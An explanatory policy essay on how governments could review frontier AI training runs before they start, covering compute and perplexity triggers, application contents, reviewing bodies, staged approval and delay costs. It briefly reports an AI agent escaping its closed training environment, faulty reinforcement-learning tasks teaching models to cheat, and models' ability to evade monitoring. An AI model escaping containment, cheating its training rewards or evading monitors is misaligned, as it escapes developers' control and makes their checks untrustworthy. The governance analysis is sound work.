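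A rule triggered by the size of a run has a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge if its purpose is to prevent cyberattacks or the theft of weights. A court would probably apply a less demanding test than it applies to censorship, because the government would not be choosing between opinions. The rule would be harder to defend if reviewers could reject a run because they disliked the political views the model might express. Reporting duties also carry some risk. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to explain how they handled hate speech and misinformation. Questions about chips and security are less likely to force a company into a political argument.

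Procedure would also affect the outcome. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship to include a quick decision, prompt access to a court, and a burden of proof on the censor. ARI's 72-hour order comes close to meeting these requirements, but the administration's unpublished framework does not. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court.

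Hamburger's argument also affects how Congress should write a law on training. If Congress extended the Common Rule to private AI research, developers could object that their duties under it depended on whether they sought generalizable knowledge. A separate statute based on the amount of computation would apply to a 10^26 FLOP run whether the company wanted to publish a discovery or sell a chatbot.

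## How would a review before training work, and what stands in its way?

Some of the early calls for reviewing training runs in advance came from AI developers. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that it might "at some point" be important to get an independent review before training future systems, but it set no date and described no procedure. OpenAI also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a run, and thought major governments should have insight into runs above a certain size.

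That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to develop one. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper's minimum standards relied on tests of a model that already existed, and it listed risk assessment before training among stricter practices that were still "nascent". One of its main reasons for regulating development was that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, which also makes a review before training hard to do well.

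At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, "as appropriate, before and during training". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could gradually build on such promises. At first, companies would notify the government of planned training runs. Later, they would also submit a safety case for each run, a structured argument that it is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear power plants need. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

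The debate in late 2026 has focused more on how fast capabilities should grow than on who should approve a run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. The same month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles for legislation in Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and pacing the frontier.

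On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if they didn't.

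OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also recently delayed training. Companies can evidently pause training when they want to, but no outside reviewer had the authority to decide when either company could resume.

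### What would trigger a review?

A regulator needs a trigger that it can check before training starts, and computation is the usual choice. Suppose a company plans to run 100,000 chips for 58 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 58 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is twice the common American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the company would have to apply.

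Many frontier models no longer need 10^26 FLOP. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than that, often far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. A Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), carries his statement. A review that applied only to single runs above 10^26 FLOP would have missed those models. Belfield's plan assumed that progress would keep coming largely from more computation, which no longer seems a safe assumption, at least at Anthropic. He acknowledged that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his plan.

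Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU, would help for a while. But it would also cover companies well behind the frontier, and better training methods would gradually make the new threshold less effective too.

A better trigger would be based on the developer. Once a company had a model near the frontier, or had used more than a set amount of computation on research in a year, it would have to apply for review before any run that it expected to match or beat its best existing model. Anderljung and colleagues similarly suggested starting with models that advance the state of the art, and mentioned 10^26 FLOP only as a first way to identify them.

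A company could try to avoid review by splitting a run into pieces or calling it product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026) address a related problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, since they want to restrict the computation that companies use to make models more capable. Their definition is broad enough to include some harmless work, so that it doesn't leave out work that speeds up progress, but it excludes activities that use little computation. A regulator could use it to add up the pieces of a divided run.

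### Could perplexity replace computation?

Altman and Brockman suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure that Pachocki had proposed a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then

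perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among eight equally likely pieces. The quantity inside the brackets is the pretraining loss. Lower values mean better prediction.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to using it as a limit, mainly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would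 have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan added that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. He also feared that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Alongside loss, he would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

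Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but independent analysts have similar worries. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as ability at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was not sure it would, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into post-training.

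A cap would also need technically skilled auditors. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but detecting a subtler one might require reading the training code and data, or training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support a cap. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and tighten the standard, and they think even an incomplete limit would give people more time.

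In a review before training, perplexity would be more useful as a forecast than as a limit. The developer could state the perplexity it expected at each point in the run, and would have to stop training and explain the difference if the measured perplexity was much lower than forecast. A company that disguised its perplexity would have to do so consistently from the first forecast to the last measurement.

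### What would the developer submit?

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists most of the information an application form would need. The developer would give the run's expected dates and computation, and describe the pretraining data, including any biological sequences and the steps taken to prevent deliberate contamination. It would predict the model's abilities and say whether they might approach a danger threshold. It would explain how it planned to monitor the model during training and protect the weights, and say where the data centre was and who owned it. It would also name the internal and external teams that would test the model, and state what resources and how many weeks they would have.

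Reviewers could check some of these answers against each other. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation, so a run's duration, computation and data should be roughly consistent with the ability the company expects. A company that booked chips for an enormous run but predicted a modest model would have to explain the mismatch.

Belfield's list covers the pretraining data but omits the reinforcement learning tasks, which is a significant gap in 2026. A task that accidentally rewards cheating can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic says it has thousands of environments for such training, and that faulty ones appear to have contributed to some recent incidents, 凤凰网 reports. Reviewers could not examine thousands of environments in a month, but they could ask how the company checks them and inspect a random sample.

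Companies may object that the application would reveal their secrets. A competitor could learn something about their costs and plans from the dates, computation and data, and a thief could use details of their security. Belfield proposes publishing little and giving the rest to the government or another trusted body. For example, the public might learn only that a company considers its security adequate, while officials see the measures themselves. He also doubts that the paperwork would be burdensome, since a company planning such an expensive run already knows when, where and how it will do it.

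This is convincing about paperwork but less so about secrecy, because a government office that held every leading developer's plans would attract spies. It would have to keep the files on isolated systems or send reviewers to read them at each company. However, developers have become more willing to disclose technical data when they think safety requires it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of the company. Pachocki thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

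### Who should decide?

Three kinds of body could review the application. The company could set up its own board, as Facebook and Google DeepMind did for studies of people. An independent organisation accredited by the government could do it, somewhat like a commercial IRB. Or a public agency could issue licences itself.

| | Company board | Independent accredited board | Government licensor |
|---|---|---|---|
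| Access to information | Best, if managers cooperate | Good, if the law guarantees it | Good, and it could include classified intelligence |
| Expertise | The company's own engineers | Specialists who see several companies' plans | Hard to recruit at public salaries |
| Power to refuse | Executives could overrule it | Binding only if a law or contract says so | Binding, subject to the courts |
| Likely speed | Days or weeks | Weeks | Weeks or months, unless the law sets a deadline |
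| Main danger | Commercial pressure on employees | Leniency towards paying clients | Political interference or dependence on the industry |

A company board could start immediately and would cost little. It would catch mistakes, but executives could ignore its advice. An accredited board with legal backing would be harder to ignore but, like a commercial IRB, might be lenient to keep its clients. A government licensor would not have that incentive, because developers could not go elsewhere for a licence. But officials could use a licence to punish a company for its politics, and staff who hope to work for a developer later may be reluctant to offend it.

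The most promising arrangement divides the work between an accredited organisation and the government. The organisation would assess the application and publish a summary of its advice. The government would assign the organisation, collect the fee, and decide whether to refuse the application. Officials who departed from the advice would have to explain why in writing, which would make favouritism easier to detect.

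Scarce expertise is a harder problem than independence. Belfield expected only a few companies to attempt frontier runs, each once or twice a year, but Anthropic's loss curve already includes three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. If five companies each made five applications a year, and each application occupied five specialists for a month, reviewing them would take 125 person-months a year, or more than ten full-time specialists. Monitoring the approved runs would take more. Ten is not many for a government, but AI companies most want to hire the same people who could do this work well, so the agency would probably have to pay more than normal public salaries or borrow staff from non-profit evaluators.

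### How well can anyone predict the model?

Reviewers would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, but developers can forecast its performance. They train a series of small models, measure how performance changes with size and data, and extrapolate the trend to the large run.

The method predicts loss better than it predicts what a model can do. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) tests it on eight standard question-answering tasks. The researchers predicted the scores of two larger models, the bigger one with 13 billion parameters and trained on 5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Their predictions were within two percentage points on four tasks and missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the bigger model took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/250 of a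 10^26 FLOP run. The tasks were also school-style questions, which are easier to score than an ability such as hacking into a bank.

Forecasting what agents can do takes longer chains of inference. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six methods against past results. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from computation or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then the score from that. A government can use forecasts based on release dates to judge what the industry will probably achieve by next summer, but they are less useful to a reviewer who wants to know whether one company's unusual mixture of training data will produce something dangerous.

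Post-training adds more uncertainty. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that most planned AI laws assumed developers would improve models by scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 supports his warning, because a reviewer who had seen an accurate forecast of GPT-4o's pretraining loss would have learned little about what o1 could do.

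Like Stanford's panel, reviewers could still ask for precautions without an exact forecast, but they would need a believable upper estimate of the model's abilities. If the company's forecast ranges from "no help to a bioterrorist" to "substantial help", reviewers can insist on security and filters appropriate to the upper end. This suggests criteria that a committee could apply fairly. It could check whether the company reports its forecast's margin of error honestly and has named the test results at which it will stop. It could also check whether the company is able to protect weights as valuable as the upper estimate implies and to contain the model while employees experiment with it.

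### Approving a run in stages

Reviewers can also decide in stages. Drug regulators let a company try an untested compound on a few dozen volunteers, then on perhaps a few hundred patients, and then on thousands, before they decide whether it is safe enough for millions of people. The results of each phase help to justify the next. A training run could proceed in a similar way, with tests of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training.

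For the run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | What the developer may do | What it must show before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Train small models | A forecast, adequate security and a plan for testing |
| First tenth of pretraining, about six days | Use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Loss within the forecast range, and no alarming abilities in a checkpoint |
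| Rest of pretraining | Use up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Test results below the agreed stopping points |
| Reinforcement learning | Train within a declared allowance | Tests of dangerous abilities, and evidence that staff can monitor the model |
| Internal use | Let employees use the model under agreed controls | Whatever the law requires for release |

At each stage the reviewers could approve the next one, approve it with conditions, ask for more information or refuse. If they missed their deadline before the first stage, the company could begin that stage but go no further. This would stop a slow agency from blocking a run, and the model would still be relatively weak when the reviewers finished. An outside assessor with access to the company's systems could confirm the test results. Belfield also suggests sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres, since a chip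 that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run.

Staged review has weaknesses that are easy to miss when comparing it with drug trials. A model may acquire a dangerous ability late, or show it only after reinforcement learning, so developers would have to give each checkpoint some quick post-training before testing it. A small first dose limits the harm a drug can do, but a thief needs to steal a checkpoint only once. By the end of pretraining, the company will have spent most of its money, so a refusal will be hard to accept. But pharmaceutical companies do abandon drugs after expensive final trials, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after training it.

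Continual updating is another difficulty. A developer may never start a clearly new project, because it can keep improving one base model for a year through reinforcement learning, new tools and new data. An approval could therefore cover the base model and a fixed allowance for later training. The developer would have to apply for an amendment if it used up the allowance, added a new kind of training, or raised the model's overall score by more than an agreed amount. Small fixes would need only a note in the file, and the developer could pause a run or undo a change without permission.

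A company that disagrees with a refusal should get written reasons and be able to appeal, first to a different panel and then to a court. Appeals would need a short deadline to be useful, because the planned model may already be obsolete after six months.

### What would a 30-day review cost?

Time matters more in AI than in most fields that need approval. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

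Suppose a company has its chips ready and then has to wait 30 days for permission. Its competitors carry on. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so during the wait the frontier moves by a factor of

2^(30 ÷ 110) ≈ 1.21

or 21%. If the review took 81 days, as central IRB approval did on average in the INVESTED trial, the factor would be 2^(81 ÷ 110) ≈ 1.67, or 67%. The best public models managed tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tests. Starting from there, the frontier would reach about 33 hours after the shorter review and 45 hours after the longer one.

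These figures assume that the trend continues, but such trends do change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If the doubling time fell to two months, task length would grow by 41% during a 30-day wait instead of 21%. The percentages also measure only task length, which is a poor guide to profit or danger. A model that can do 33-hour tasks is not necessarily 21% more useful than one that can do 27-hour tasks.

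The calculation also assumes that only one company waits. If every American developer faced the same 30 days, none would lose ground to another, though all would lose some to foreign companies. A single wait delays each later model by 30 days but does not slow progress after that. Waits add up when each run has to follow the last, so four in a year would delay development by 120 days, long enough for the frontier to more than double.

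People who want AI to slow down may see the delay as a benefit. For that purpose, though, a limit on the pace of development would be more honest than a slow committee and would treat companies more equally.

Most of the delay is avoidable, because a company spends months securing chips, assembling data and training small models before a large run. If it applied 60 days before the planned start, reviewers could work during this preparation, as in the FDA's pilot programme for drug trials.

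| Length of review | Frontier moves if the company applies when it is ready to train | Frontier moves if it applies 60 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 0% |
| 81 days | 67% | 14%, for the remaining 21 days |

The company will not have a final plan 60 days ahead, since it will still be learning from its small models. Reviewers could start with the parts that change least, such as data centre security and contracts with outside testers, and examine the forecast last. If a late change needed five more days, the frontier would move about 3% in that time. Pauses for tests during the run could cause as much delay or more, unless the developer kept training while its staff tested the latest checkpoint. Continuing to train during tests would be reasonable in the early stages but risky near a threshold.

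### What if other countries don't review their runs?

An American agency cannot refuse a training run in China. Developers raise a similar point about their domestic rivals, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives increasingly describe a race they cannot safely slow on their own. A law that covers every American developer solves the problem of domestic rivals but not of foreign ones.

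How much this matters depends on how long the review takes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an early pause and a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Their disagreement has little bearing on a 30-day review that overlaps with preparation, but it would matter a great deal if reviewers began refusing runs, because a refusal could last until someone solved a difficult safety problem.

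Review could also protect part of the lead. A foreign competitor that steals a model's weights saves itself the cost of training, and each developer would have to show in its application that its security was good enough before there were any weights to steal. Larsen and his co-authors point out that if training were held back while research continued, companies would accumulate better methods that they were not allowed to use, and someone could leak or steal those too. Reviewers would therefore have to look at how a company protected its research as well as its finished models.

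Belfield proposes that other countries be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their systems for regulating frontier training. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so the threat to withhold them would be credible at first, but it would also give excluded countries a strong reason to develop their own. By June 2026 both leading American developers supported an international body of some kind, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. Creating one could take years. In the meantime, an American law would have to cover American developers wherever they train their models, and not just data centres in the US, or a company that disliked the reviewers could avoid them by renting chips abroad.
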